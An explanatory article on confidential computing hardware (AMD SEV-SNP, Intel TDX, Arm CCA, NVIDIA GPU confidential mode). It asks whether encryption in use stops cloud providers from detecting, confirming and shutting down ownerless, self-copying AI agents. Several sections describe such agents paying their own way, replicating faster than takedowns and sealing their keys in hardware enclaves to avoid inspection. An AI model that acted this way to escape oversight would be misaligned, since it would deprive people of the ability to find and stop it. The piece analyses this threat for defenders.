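# Confidential computing and what a cloud provider can know about its tenants' workloads

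## Rented machines, encryption in use and AI workloads without an owner

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep the contents of a computer's memory secret from whoever operates the computer. It matters most in the cloud, where customers (tenants) rent computers that a provider operates. The provider can ordinarily read whatever a tenant's programs hold in memory, but confidential computing prevents this, or at least makes it much harder. Hospitals and banks have reasons to want this that have little to do with AI. A newer worry is that an AI system could be running on rented hardware with nobody in charge of it. The provider would be the obvious party to inspect the system, but the encryption would hinder the inspection.

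### The machine and the software beneath it

A cloud customer often rents a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical server's processor time, memory, storage and network access that behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system and programs. One server can run several virtual machines. The tenant decides what happens inside the virtual machine, and the provider runs everything underneath, including the hypervisor, the software that creates the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. According to *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, the hypervisor and its supporting software keep the virtual machines apart and control which devices each one may use. They also start, pause and stop the machines, move them between servers and take snapshots, which are saved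 copies of a machine at one moment.

This arrangement gives the provider access to tenants' memory. A virtual machine has no memory of its own, so the hypervisor assigns it pages of the server's physical memory and tracks which pages belong to whom. The hypervisor traditionally runs in the processor's most privileged mode, and the processor hands control to it whenever a tenant's software attempts a privileged operation. The hypervisor can therefore reach all of the tenant's memory, while the tenant can't reach the hypervisor's.

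In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum used this access to detect attacks. They wanted an intrusion detector that an intruder could not switch off, so they moved it out of the machine it was guarding and had it watch through the hypervisor, which can access the processor's registers, all of the memory and the contents of storage. They called the method virtual machine introspection and detected real attacks with a prototype named Livewire, which required some changes to the hypervisor. The same access is also a risk to tenants. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that a provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, even when those customers encrypt their disks and network traffic.

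Workload inspection means a provider reading the memory, disk and processes of a tenant's machine. The hypervisor can read raw memory pages and register values from outside, but it is harder to work out which files and running programs they represent. Garfinkel and Rosenblum did this using knowledge of how the tenant's operating system lays out its data. An intruder who tampers with that layout can mislead the observer, although cruder checks, such as scanning for known byte patterns, still work. A provider looking for a language model in a tenant's memory would also have to work out what the raw bytes represent.

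*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, drew on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies. It found that providers do not currently collect their customers' code and data, and that they typically cannot retain or inspect it, by design. They do collect metadata, the records a provider keeps about a machine without reading its contents. These include the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, the type and amount of hardware rented and for how many hours, the power draw, and the network traffic. Some providers also record how hard each chip is working. A customer can fake a name fairly easily, but it is close to impossible to fake the hardware bill.

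A cloud provider can in principle read what is on an ordinary rented machine, but mostly doesn't. Any estimate of what defenders lose when tenants use encryption should start from that fact rather than assume that providers read everything.

Large AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. A tenant that rents a bare GPU machine gets little more than the hardware. It loads a model of its own choosing and sends it prompts over a connection that the provider carries but need not be able to read. A customer of a hosted model instead sends its prompts to the company that runs the model, and that company's software normally needs them in readable form to compute an answer. The company can log the prompts, filter them, and close an account over what they contain. ANSSI says that once a provider's own service processes the data, the user has to trust that provider.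 It says the same of services that providers market as "confidential" but run themselves, since the user has no meaningful way to verify them.

An AI system that runs an openly downloadable model on rented GPUs avoids all the monitoring that hosted-model companies do, and the machine's provider is almost the only outside party that can observe it. If a system instead rents a small server and uses a hosted model, encrypting the server would hide its files and plans from the cloud provider, but the model's operator would still receive every prompt.

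### At rest, in transit, in use

Data is at rest when it is on a disk, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a program is working on it. Encryption is now routine for data at rest and in transit. Microsoft, for example, says its Azure cloud already encrypts both, and describes confidential computing as the addition for data in use. Without confidential computing, a tenant can encrypt its disk and all its connections and still be exposed, because its programs need the data decrypted to work on it. The decrypted data sits in memory, usually along with the keys.

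Encryption in use came last mainly because it is harder. A file can stay encrypted until someone opens it, but a processor can't run ordinary calculations on encrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption gets around this with mathematics that allows computing on data without decrypting it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the industry body that standardised the term, rates the speed of homomorphic encryption as low, compared with high to medium for the hardware approach. A typical homomorphic scheme also can't prove that the right calculation took place.

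The hardware approach leaves the data readable inside the processor and prevents anyone else from reading it. The protection has to be in hardware because, as the consortium argues, security at any layer of a computer is only as strong as the layers below it. A tenant's software runs above the hypervisor, which controls the virtual machine's memory, so no program inside that machine can reliably hide from it. Tenants therefore had to wait for chip makers to build protection beneath the hypervisor.

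Demand was also slow to arrive. *Confidential computing*, an explainer from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), links the technique's growing importance to organisations moving their processing out of their own data centres and losing direct control of it. In a companion paper for general readers, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) adds that attackers shifted to memory as disks and networks became better defended. One of its examples is the breach at the retailer Target, where malware scraped data from memory.

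Chip makers built the trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the hardware isolates and encrypts part of a processor's work against all other software, including the host's. A TEE can protect anything from one component of a program to a whole virtual machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it by three assurances: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, change that data or change the code. Those parties include the hypervisor, the provider's administrators and the owner of the building. Many TEEs also support attestation, a signed report from the hardware that lets someone far away check which code is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where cryptography, cryptocurrency and AI meet, compares a TEE to a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals only the outputs its programmer selected.

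The definition should include two limits. First, the consortium claims only "a level of assurance", and its stated aim is to make an attack by the machine's operator not worth the trouble, rather than impossible. ANSSI advises against relying on the technology where the provider itself might be hostile. Second, a TEE protects secrecy and integrity but not availability, so whoever runs the host can still switch the machine off.

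### AI workloads that nobody answers for

An ownerless AI workload is an AI system that keeps running on rented or seized computers with no person or organisation directing it or answering for it. The closest concept in the research literature is the "self-sovereign agent", which Qu, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs to keep running and acts without ongoing human participation. They contrast it with today's agents, which they call delegated programs because a user launches them, sets their goals and pays for their computers.

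Their paper describes the path between the two as a series of levels, which are useful because each one changes what is needed to shut the system down.

- At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. Revoking the credentials ends it.
- At level 2 the agent pays its own way. Its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating cost, E[R] ≥ C, where C adds up model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It still lives on one host or one account, so shutting that down disables it however much money it has.
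- At level 3 it can rent new machines and copy itself onto them. The line of copies survives if new ones start faster than defenders remove old ones, which the paper writes as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.
- At level 4 it also rewrites its own tactics and code as platforms respond.

This is close to an ownerless workload but not the same. A system on seized machines doesn't need to earn its rent, so the revenue condition doesn't apply. Some of the designs that Qu and colleagues discuss also effectively have owners, because the copies share a wallet that the developer set up or pay the developer a kind of tax on their surplus. A court can pursue whoever collects the money. The clear case of an ownerless workload is the design in which every copy holds its own wallet and the developer keeps no control or income.

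An AI system could end up without an owner if its developer releases it as an experiment and walks away, or loses control of it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an openly speculative paper, considers the case where the person behind an agent dies. The agents it describes generate their own cryptographic keys and seal them inside a TEE, so that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the keys or inspect the agent's state. The encryption therefore blocks the agent's creator as well as outside searches, which is part of how the agent comes to have no owner.

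Other workloads can look similar from outside. A fraud gang's phishing system may be rented under a false name and paid for in cryptocurrency, as an ownerless system might be, but somebody directs it and profits from it, and the police can in principle arrest them. A forgotten server, such as a test chatbot that a company never switched off, has nobody directing it, but it does have an account holder whom the provider can email and bill. The program also does nothing to keep itself running, so it stops when the payments do. A workload can also change type over time, and Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out harmless could drift into illegal work simply because it pays better.

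It is doubtful that any fully self-sovereign agent exists. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues accepted that there were none, and pointed to partial examples such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Among their evidence that obstacles remain, they cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of freelance jobs. That figure predates the current models and is probably a poor guide to them. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but treat the question of which of these threats are realistic as an open research problem. Defenders would be preparing for something that may still be rare or hypothetical, though a self-copying system could do harm out of proportion to its numbers, as botnets did.

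The case for searching rented machines is that when an AI system has no owner, there is nobody to warn, sue or arrest, so the machines are the main thing left to act on. If the system copies itself, shutting down the one server that drew a complaint achieves little until defenders have found the others.

### Detecting, confirming and stopping

"Finding and shutting down" such a system involves three tasks. Detecting means noticing that one of the many machines a provider rents out deserves suspicion. Confirming means establishing what is running on that machine and whether anyone is responsible for it. Stopping means ending the system on that machine and on any other that holds a copy.

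The tasks draw on different powers. The ratings in *Governing Through the Cloud* give a rough idea of which ones a provider has:

| Task | What a provider might do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Recognise large-scale AI training or use from metadata | Likely feasible |
| Confirm | Verify the particular code or data in a workload | Not possible without observing the code or data directly |
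| Stop | Cut off a customer's account | Highly feasible, and already common |
| Stop | Cut off a particular model | Not possible without observing the code or data directly |

The paper focuses on frontier AI companies with clusters of thousands of chips. A single agent on one or two GPUs would stand out far less, so the rating for detection is probably too generous for that case. Cutting off an account is simpler and also works on encrypted machines, but it stops only the copies of the agent that the provider can connect to that account.

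Confirming that a workload has no owner would be hard even without encryption, because whether it has an owner is a fact about people. A full copy of the machine's memory might reveal a model, its instructions and its wallet keys without showing whether anyone reads its reports. To settle that, an investigator would need to trace payments, check identities and try to contact the account holder. A provider can attempt all of this without reading the machine's memory.

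Encryption in use prevents a cloud provider from seeing the contents of a rented machine, but the provider still controls the hardware and the account and can turn the machine off. The question is whether this encryption prevents defenders from detecting an AI workload that has no owner, confirming what it is, or stopping it.

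## How a confidential virtual machine shuts out its host

A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs as a trusted execution environment. The hypervisor still manages it, but the provider does not control the part of the processor that holds the memory encryption keys and checks the hypervisor's changes to memory.

On AMD's server chips, that part is the secure processor, a small separate microcontroller running firmware that AMD signs. Intel uses a software module that it signs and that runs in memory the hypervisor can't access. AMD publishes the commands its firmware accepts, so a machine on its current design, SEV-SNP, is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

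### From launch to shutdown

To launch a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor first gives the secure processor a 4 KB page of memory. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the secure processor uses this page to store the new machine's records, encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot read them, and generates a random memory key. The hypervisor then picks an identifying number for the machine, and the secure processor loads the key into the matching slot of the memory controller. The number selects the key whenever the machine uses its memory. The hypervisor knows the number, but the key is held in hardware registers that software cannot read directly, according to AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020). The number of slots limits how many encrypted machines can run at once. AMD's feature list gives 15 keys for its first EPYC server chips and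 1,006 for the 8004 and 9004 series.

The tenant can attach a policy that the firmware enforces for the rest of the machine's life. The policy sets, for example, the oldest firmware the machine will accept and whether the machine may move to another server. One bit in the policy allows debugging, which includes firmware commands that decrypt the machine's memory, so a tenant who wants secrecy has to leave it off.

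The hypervisor also supplies what the machine boots from, usually a firmware image, the virtual counterpart of a PC's BIOS. These first pages arrive unencrypted, so the provider can read them, and AMD advises tenants to keep secrets out of them. The secure processor encrypts the pages and hashes their contents, together with the address and type of each page, into a running digest. The final digest is the measurement. Because it covers the addresses, it also changes if the hypervisor loads the correct pages at the wrong addresses.

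The provider therefore knows what the machine booted from, but not what it loads afterwards. For example, a machine might start from a stock Linux image and then fetch a language model over an encrypted connection. Its measurement would cover only the stock image.

Once the machine is running, the processor's cores and caches hold its data unencrypted, and the hardware uses the machine's number to keep its cached data separate. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way out to RAM and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor gets only ciphertext if it reads the machine's RAM. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing there, using a table that records who owns each 4 KB page. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts each table entry at 16 bytes, so the table takes up about 4 GB on a server with 1 TB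 of memory. The article also reports slowdowns of roughly 2 to 4% on standard benchmarks, so most tenants have little performance reason to avoid confidential virtual machines.

A confidential virtual machine still has to exchange data with devices outside it, so its operating system marks some memory pages as shared. Traffic to disks and network cards normally passes through these pages, which the hypervisor can read. The tenant therefore has to encrypt that traffic in software, as a careful tenant would on any rented machine.

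Control often passes back to the hypervisor, for instance when a timer goes off. The processor's registers then hold whatever the tenant's program was working on, which might be part of a password or a key. SEV-SNP encrypts the registers before the hypervisor takes over. Intel's module copies them into protected memory and wipes the originals. When the virtual machine needs a service from the hypervisor, its software has to explicitly share the relevant values.

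The hypervisor can also move pages out to disk, or save the entire machine there. The secure processor first encrypts each page and attaches an authentication tag. When a page returns, the secure processor checks that it is unchanged and is going back to its old address. The provider can therefore still take snapshots but can't read them.

When the machine shuts down, the hypervisor issues a command that destroys the machine's records, including the firmware's copy of the key. Every core that ran the machine has to clear its caches before another machine can reuse the number, because the caches still hold readable data. The hypervisor gets the RAM back with only ciphertext in it. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* warns that machines using Intel's technology take longer to shut down than ordinary ones, and that the delay grows with memory size.

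As with any TEE, the provider can shut down a confidential virtual machine without the tenant's agreement. But shutting down a machine it finds suspicious destroys the only readable copy of the machine's memory, which can make it harder to establish what system was running.

### The encryption formula

AMD (2022), in guidance for programmers, describes the encryption as an "XOR-Encrypt-XOR" construction. XOR, written ⊕, combines two strings of bits so that applying the same string twice restores the original. The memory controller works on blocks of 16 bytes:

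C = E_K(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

P is the plaintext block and C the ciphertext that goes to RAM. K is the machine's key, E_K is encryption with the standard cipher AES under that key, and a is the physical address of the block. T(a) is the "tweak", a 16-byte value that the controller computes from the address. Decryption reverses the steps, with D_K as the inverse of E_K:

P = D_K(C ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

The tweak makes the same plaintext encrypt differently at each address, which hides repetition in memory. A machine may have millions of blocks containing only zeros, and without the tweak they would all have the same ciphertext, so an observer could map them. If an attacker copies a block of ciphertext to another address, the tweak also makes it decrypt to nonsense.

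But from one write to the next at the same address, only P can change on the right-hand side of the formula. The key stays the same while the machine runs. The tweak depends on the address and, since the second generation of EPYC chips, on a random value that the server generates at startup. The same plaintext at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores 0 at some address, then 1, then 0 again. A hypervisor reading the RAM after each write would find three blocks that it couldn't decrypt, but the third would be identical to the first. If the provider knew that the first value was 0, it would know the third one too. *Heracles* (Schlueter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes one of the working attacks that exploit such repeats.

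To avoid the repeats, the chip would need a value that changes with every write, such as a counter. It would have to store a counter for each block, fetch it on each read and protect it from tampering, which would take memory and time. Intel's older SGX technology, which protects part of a program rather than a whole machine, originally had stronger memory integrity protection. ANSSI says that SGX's second version dropped memory integrity to gain speed and more flexible memory management.

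The chip makers have mostly chosen to hide the ciphertext. On Intel's TDX, software that tries to read a protected machine's memory from outside gets a fixed pattern. AMD's newer chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which returns constant values. Neither measure fixes the basic weakness of the encryption formula. Intel and the more recent AMD chips use XTS, a close relative of that formula, and a dissertation by Wilke treats the memory encryption in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP as deterministic. Someone with a probe on the wires between processor and RAM could still watch for repeated ciphertext.

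### What each design added

AMD's first version, SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted memory but left the registers readable. A year later, SEV-ES encrypted the registers too. AMD describes the hypervisor that these two versions guard against as "benign but vulnerable", meaning that the provider doesn't intend to attack its tenants but the hypervisor may have bugs that someone else exploits. AMD designed SEV-SNP, available on chips that began shipping in 2021, to guard against a malicious hypervisor.

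| Design | Memory secrecy | Register secrecy | Protection against remapped or replayed pages | Whom the tenant has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Yes | No | No | AMD, and the provider's good intentions |
| AMD SEV-ES | Yes | Yes | No | AMD, and the provider's good intentions |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Yes, against software | AMD |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | Yes, against software | Intel |
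| Arm CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes, against software | Arm and the company that makes the chip |
| AWS Nitro | By Amazon's own design | By Amazon's own design | By Amazon's own design | Amazon |

The fourth column matters because an attacker can do damage without decrypting anything. In a replay attack, the hypervisor saves the ciphertext of a page and writes it back later. The key and address haven't changed, so the old page decrypts correctly. If the page held a list of authorised users, somebody the tenant had since removed would be back on it. In a remapping attack, the hypervisor changes the tables it controls that translate the virtual machine's addresses into physical ones, so that an address points to the wrong page.

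SEV-SNP aims to ensure that when a machine reads a private page, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The ownership table stops replays by preventing the hypervisor from writing to the machine's pages. To prevent remapping, the table also marks each page the hypervisor newly assigns as unvalidated, and only software inside the machine can validate it. If the hypervisor later points a validated address at a different page, that page is still unvalidated, so the next access raises an error that reveals the switch. This protection depends on the tenant's operating system never validating the same address twice.

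TDX, introduced with the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon server processors, also encrypts memory and processor state and protects their integrity (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, *Intel TDX Demystified*, 2023). Intel's module handles much of what AMD's ownership table does. The module controls the address tables for private memory, and the hypervisor has to go through it to add or remove a page. According to Intel's white paper, TDX also uses a 28-bit check code for each small unit of memory that the processor fetches. If the data no longer matches its code, the processor terminates the virtual machine. A random alteration would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts.

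Someone with physical access to the server's memory modules could still replace both the data and its authentication code with an older pair, and Intel states that TDX does not defend against this. AMD likewise excludes attacks on the memory wiring of a running server from its threat model.

Arm designs processor architectures that other companies turn into chips. In its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a protected machine is called a realm. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, sits between realms and the hypervisor and does a similar job to Intel's module. The hardware checks memory accesses against a table of which pages belong to realms, and raises a fault if the hypervisor tries to read one of those pages.

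Memory encryption alone does not shut out the host. AMD also sells a feature that encrypts all of a server's memory with one key and works with any operating system. It protects against a thief who removes the memory modules, but the hypervisor can still read the data because the memory controller decrypts it for whatever software is running on the server.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a system to stay secure. For an ordinary rented machine, it includes the provider's hypervisor. AMD's design for SEV-SNP removes the hypervisor, the server's BIOS, the device drivers and the other virtual machines from this base, and assumes that all of them may be working together against the tenant. The base still includes the chip, its firmware and everything inside the protected machine.

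A confidential virtual machine contains a lot of software, usually including a complete operating system. If the tenant's web server has a security hole, an intruder can get in through it even if the memory is encrypted.

Some of the software inside the machine may also come from the provider. ANSSI says that cloud companies often supply the firmware that boots a confidential machine and the virtual security chip that records later stages of the boot, and that tenants typically can't control either. On Azure, Microsoft also supplies a "paravisor", a layer inside the machine that handles the new security protocols for operating systems with limited support for them. SEV-SNP makes such layers possible by dividing the inside of a machine into four privilege levels, and code at the top level can access all of the machine's private memory. A tenant whose provider wrote that code is trusting the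 provider not to have left a way in. The measurement can show which version of the code is running, but someone has to examine that version to learn what it does.

The design of AWS Nitro requires the tenant to trust the provider. Amazon builds its own server hardware, runs storage and networking on separate cards, and uses a small hypervisor that its staff cannot log in to. This is a real obstacle to a curious or bribed employee, but the isolation depends on hardware and software that Amazon controls. SEV-SNP and TDX instead depend on keys held in another company's chip, where the provider cannot read them. Customers can split off part of a Nitro machine as an enclave, which has no network connection or permanent storage of its own, and Amazon signs the enclave's attestation reports.

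Amazon would in principle have to change its own system to read a tenant's memory on Nitro. It also rents out machines with SEV-SNP, where it would need AMD's help or a flaw in the chip to read that memory.

### Attestation

The tenant can't see the server, so it needs evidence that the encryption is on and that the provider hasn't altered the boot code. SEV-SNP provides this evidence as follows.

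1. During the launch, the secure processor computes the measurement and keeps it.
2. Later, a verifier contacts the machine and sends it a random number. The verifier is often a key server that holds the password to the machine's encrypted disk.
3. Software in the machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the random number and requests a report containing the result.
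4. The secure processor writes a report with this hash, the measurement, the machine's policy and the versions of the chip's firmware, and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate for the chip's signing key. An intermediate AMD key has signed that certificate, and AMD's root key has signed the intermediate one. The verifier already has the root key, so it can follow the chain from the report to AMD.
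6. The verifier compares the contents of the report with its own rules. If everything matches, it encrypts the disk password with the machine's public key and sends it over.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The public key ties the report to one machine, because only the holder of the matching private key can read the reply. The chip derives its signing key partly from its firmware versions, in a way that prevents old firmware from being passed off as new. This matters because AMD fixes security holes in SEV-SNP through firmware updates.

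For a small worked example, take a clinic that keeps its disk password on a server in its own office. To keep the numbers short, suppose that the whole boot image is the word "hello". The common hash function SHA-256 turns this into a string that begins 2cf24dba. Changing the first letter to a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. The clinic requires the first measurement, firmware version 22 or later, debugging switched off and a valid chain of certificates. Four machines request the password:

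| Machine | Measurement | Firmware | Debugging | Certificate chain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2cf24dba… | 24 | Off | Valid | Send the password |
| B | 185f8db3… | 24 | Off | Valid | Refuse: the boot image has changed |
| C | 2cf24dba… | 19 | Off | Valid | Refuse: the firmware is too old |
| D | 2cf24dba… | 24 | Off | Invalid | Refuse: no genuine chip signed the report |

Machine B's report has a valid signature because a genuine chip correctly measured the altered image. The signature shows where the report came from, but the verifier also needs to know the expected measurement, which someone must compute beforehand from a trusted copy of the image.

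AMD's original SEV had a more limited procedure, which worked only during launch. *AMD Memory Encryption*, part of the documentation for the open-source virtualisation program QEMU, gives the formula. The secure processor hashes the boot firmware, the hashes of the operating system's kernel and the initial register values into a digest. It then combines the digest with its version number, the policy and a random number, using a secret key it shares with the tenant. Only someone with that key could check the result, whereas any third party can check a SEV-SNP signature.

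Intel's procedure uses SGX. The processor produces a report that software can check only on the same server. A small protected program there, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs a version that can be verified elsewhere. TDX also has registers to which software in the virtual machine can add measurements after launch, so a report can cover programs loaded later if the software records them.

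The biggest gap in practice is that the evidence covers so little of the machine. The chip automatically measures only the initial pages. For the evidence to cover more, each boot stage has to check the next, up to and including the tenant's own programs. In October 2025 ANSSI judged this impossible for confidential virtual machines on existing cloud services, partly because the provider's boot firmware often could not be reviewed and the checks usually stopped once the operating system had started.

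The provider also has some control over the reports. It can have them signed with a key that AMD issues to the provider instead of the chip's own key, and it can blank out the chip's serial number. Newer firmware lets the hypervisor request a virtual machine's report directly. The provider learns only a little more about a tenant this way, since it supplied the boot image.

The hypervisor gets ciphertext when it reads the machine's memory, even if nobody ever requests an attestation report. The secure processor creates the encryption key and loads it before the machine runs its first instruction, and software in the machine can request a report only after that. AMD's firmware has a setting that leaves all reports on a server unsigned, and it doesn't affect the memory keys.

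A tenant that never checks whether encryption is on and the boot code is correct is trusting the provider on both. ANSSI still recommends confidential machines because they make it harder for an administrator to read memory directly. They are easy to get. On Google Cloud, a customer selects the option when creating a machine but can't convert an existing one. An AI system that no one is responsible for could also select it and get the same encrypted memory as a hospital without anyone verifying anything, unless the provider required attestation for service.

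## How the protection extends to GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects the server's main processor and RAM, but most of a language model's computation runs on a GPU. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, connected to the main processor by PCIe, the standard link for plug-in hardware. To run a model, software sends the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) across this link into the GPU's memory, followed by the user's prompt. The GPU stores its intermediate results, called activations, in the same memory.

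With an ordinary GPU, the provider can read all of this even if the virtual machine is confidential. Data for the GPU passes through the same shared pages as traffic to disks and network cards. A tenant can encrypt what it sends to a disk, because the disk can store data without decrypting it, but a GPU has to calculate with the data and so needs it in readable form.

The host can also read a GPU's control registers and memory more directly, through the address windows that PCIe devices provide. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., MLSys 2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, notes that administrators can use these windows freely when a GPU is in its normal mode. It also cites earlier work in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe bus traffic.

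A provider searching for an unexplained AI system would find the strongest evidence, the model itself, in the GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode hides that evidence by blocking the host from the GPU's memory and encrypting the traffic between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. It only works with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor.

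### One request on an H100

Much of the design is secret. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from NVIDIA (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), outlines it. Gu and colleagues reconstructed more of it by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the data exchanged between the drivers and an H100, though their account of the inside of the chip rests partly on patents and inference.

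The preparation goes as follows:

1. The provider switches confidential mode on. The card stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. The GPU boots. Its security processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall closes most of the control registers and a protected region of memory to the host. The region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory.
3. The provider assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver in that machine and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read. From this secret they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.
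4. The tenant checks the GPU's attestation report and marks the GPU as ready.
5. The tenant's software loads the model.

When a user sends the model a contract to summarise, the text arrives over an encrypted web connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The tenant's software decrypts the text there and turns it into numbers. The driver encrypts the numbers with one of the keys it shares with the GPU and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of shared memory that the host and the GPU can both access. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

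The GPU then runs the model. Once one of its computing units has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops that unit from accessing any memory outside that region, so a program can't write the prompt somewhere the host could read. When the reply is ready, the copy engine encrypts it and returns it through a bounce buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it and sends it to the user over the encrypted web connection. The whole exchange passes through the host, which sees the contract and the summary only as ciphertext.

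The traffic uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts a message and also detects changes to it. In simplified form:

C = P ⊕ S(K, n)

P, C and K stand for plaintext, ciphertext and key, as before. S is a stream of bits that AES generates from K and n, a 96-bit number that changes with each message. The sender also computes a tag from K, n and C, and the receiver rejects the message if it computes a different tag.

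Because the number changes with each message, two identical prompts produce different ciphertexts, so this traffic doesn't have the repeats that weaken RAM encryption. The number also prevents replays, because each side keeps its own count. If the host records message 7 and sends it again, the receiver's count is already at 8 and the tag doesn't match. This adds far less overhead than it would for RAM, because a channel needs only one counter at each end.

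The software must never use the same number twice with one key. If it did, an eavesdropper could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out S, leaving P₁ ⊕ P₂, a mix of the two plaintexts. So the software has to replace the key before the numbers run out. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) warned that its eight-GPU mode for Hopper couldn't replace keys while running and that an application would crash once it had used up the numbers. Tenants had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

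Data in the H100's memory is not encrypted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that only access control protects it. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA does not defend against someone opening the package to probe the connections because it considers that attack too impractical. On the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic between the GPU and its memory.

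When the tenant has finished, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the protected region before anyone else can read it.

### What GPU attestation covers

Each GPU leaves the factory with a private key in its fuses. At startup, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports. A report can hold up to 64 measurements of the firmware and settings.

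A verifier inside the virtual machine follows the chain of certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks with one NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads the expected measurements from another, and compares them with those in the report. Because NVIDIA wrote the firmware, the tenant doesn't have to work out the expected values as it would for its own boot image. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 2026 blog post, also describes a remote service that checks the GPU's evidence together with the processor's. The check normally happens once at startup and doesn't slow down later requests.

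The attestation report can show a verifier that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware in confidential mode, but it doesn't describe the model. The report would be the same whether the tenant was analysing X-rays or running a phishing agent.

The tenant can also skip the check. The driver refuses work until someone sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation software sets the flag after a successful check, but NVIDIA says users can set it by hand. The encryption still works if they do, as it does in a virtual machine that nobody attests.

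### What the host keeps

The provider decides whether confidential mode is available. A tenant can refuse to use a GPU whose attestation shows the wrong setting, but it can't make the provider change that setting. Providers can therefore limit confidential GPUs to customers they have checked, which doesn't require breaking any encryption.

Once a workload is running, the provider can still reset the GPU, detach it, give it to another virtual machine or cut its power. It can try to install different firmware, but the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. None of this lets the provider read the model. Turning off confidential computing mode requires a reset, which erases any evidence in the GPU's memory, just as shutting down the virtual machine erases any evidence in its RAM.

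Gu and colleagues tested how much the firewall hides by scanning the H100's entire 16 MB register window from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA hasn't publicly explained what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those 1,042 reveal anything useful about a workload.

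Large data centres also manage servers through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that works even when the server is off. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode lets this controller read only anonymous health information from the GPU. The mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection.

Confidential computing mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, which count events inside the chip while a program runs. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow, but NVIDIA disables them in this mode because the counts could reveal what the GPU is doing. A provider could otherwise have tried to use them to tell a language model from, say, a physics simulation without reading any data. A separate development mode leaves the counters on and encrypts the traffic as usual, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

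### From one GPU to a rack

Some capable models fit on one GPU. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly downloadable model from OpenAI, takes up 59 GiB, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues used have 80 GB each. Larger models have to be split across several GPUs. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights, so even at one byte per weight it would need at least five H100s. These would have to exchange activations constantly, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

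The first version of confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. For larger jobs on Hopper, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, which gives a single tenant all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA says that leaving it unencrypted improves performance, and that attestation in this mode also covers the switches. No other tenant shares the GPUs or switches, so the main remaining risk is that someone physically taps the links inside the server.

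The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware for NVLink and can protect up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, along with the traffic between them.

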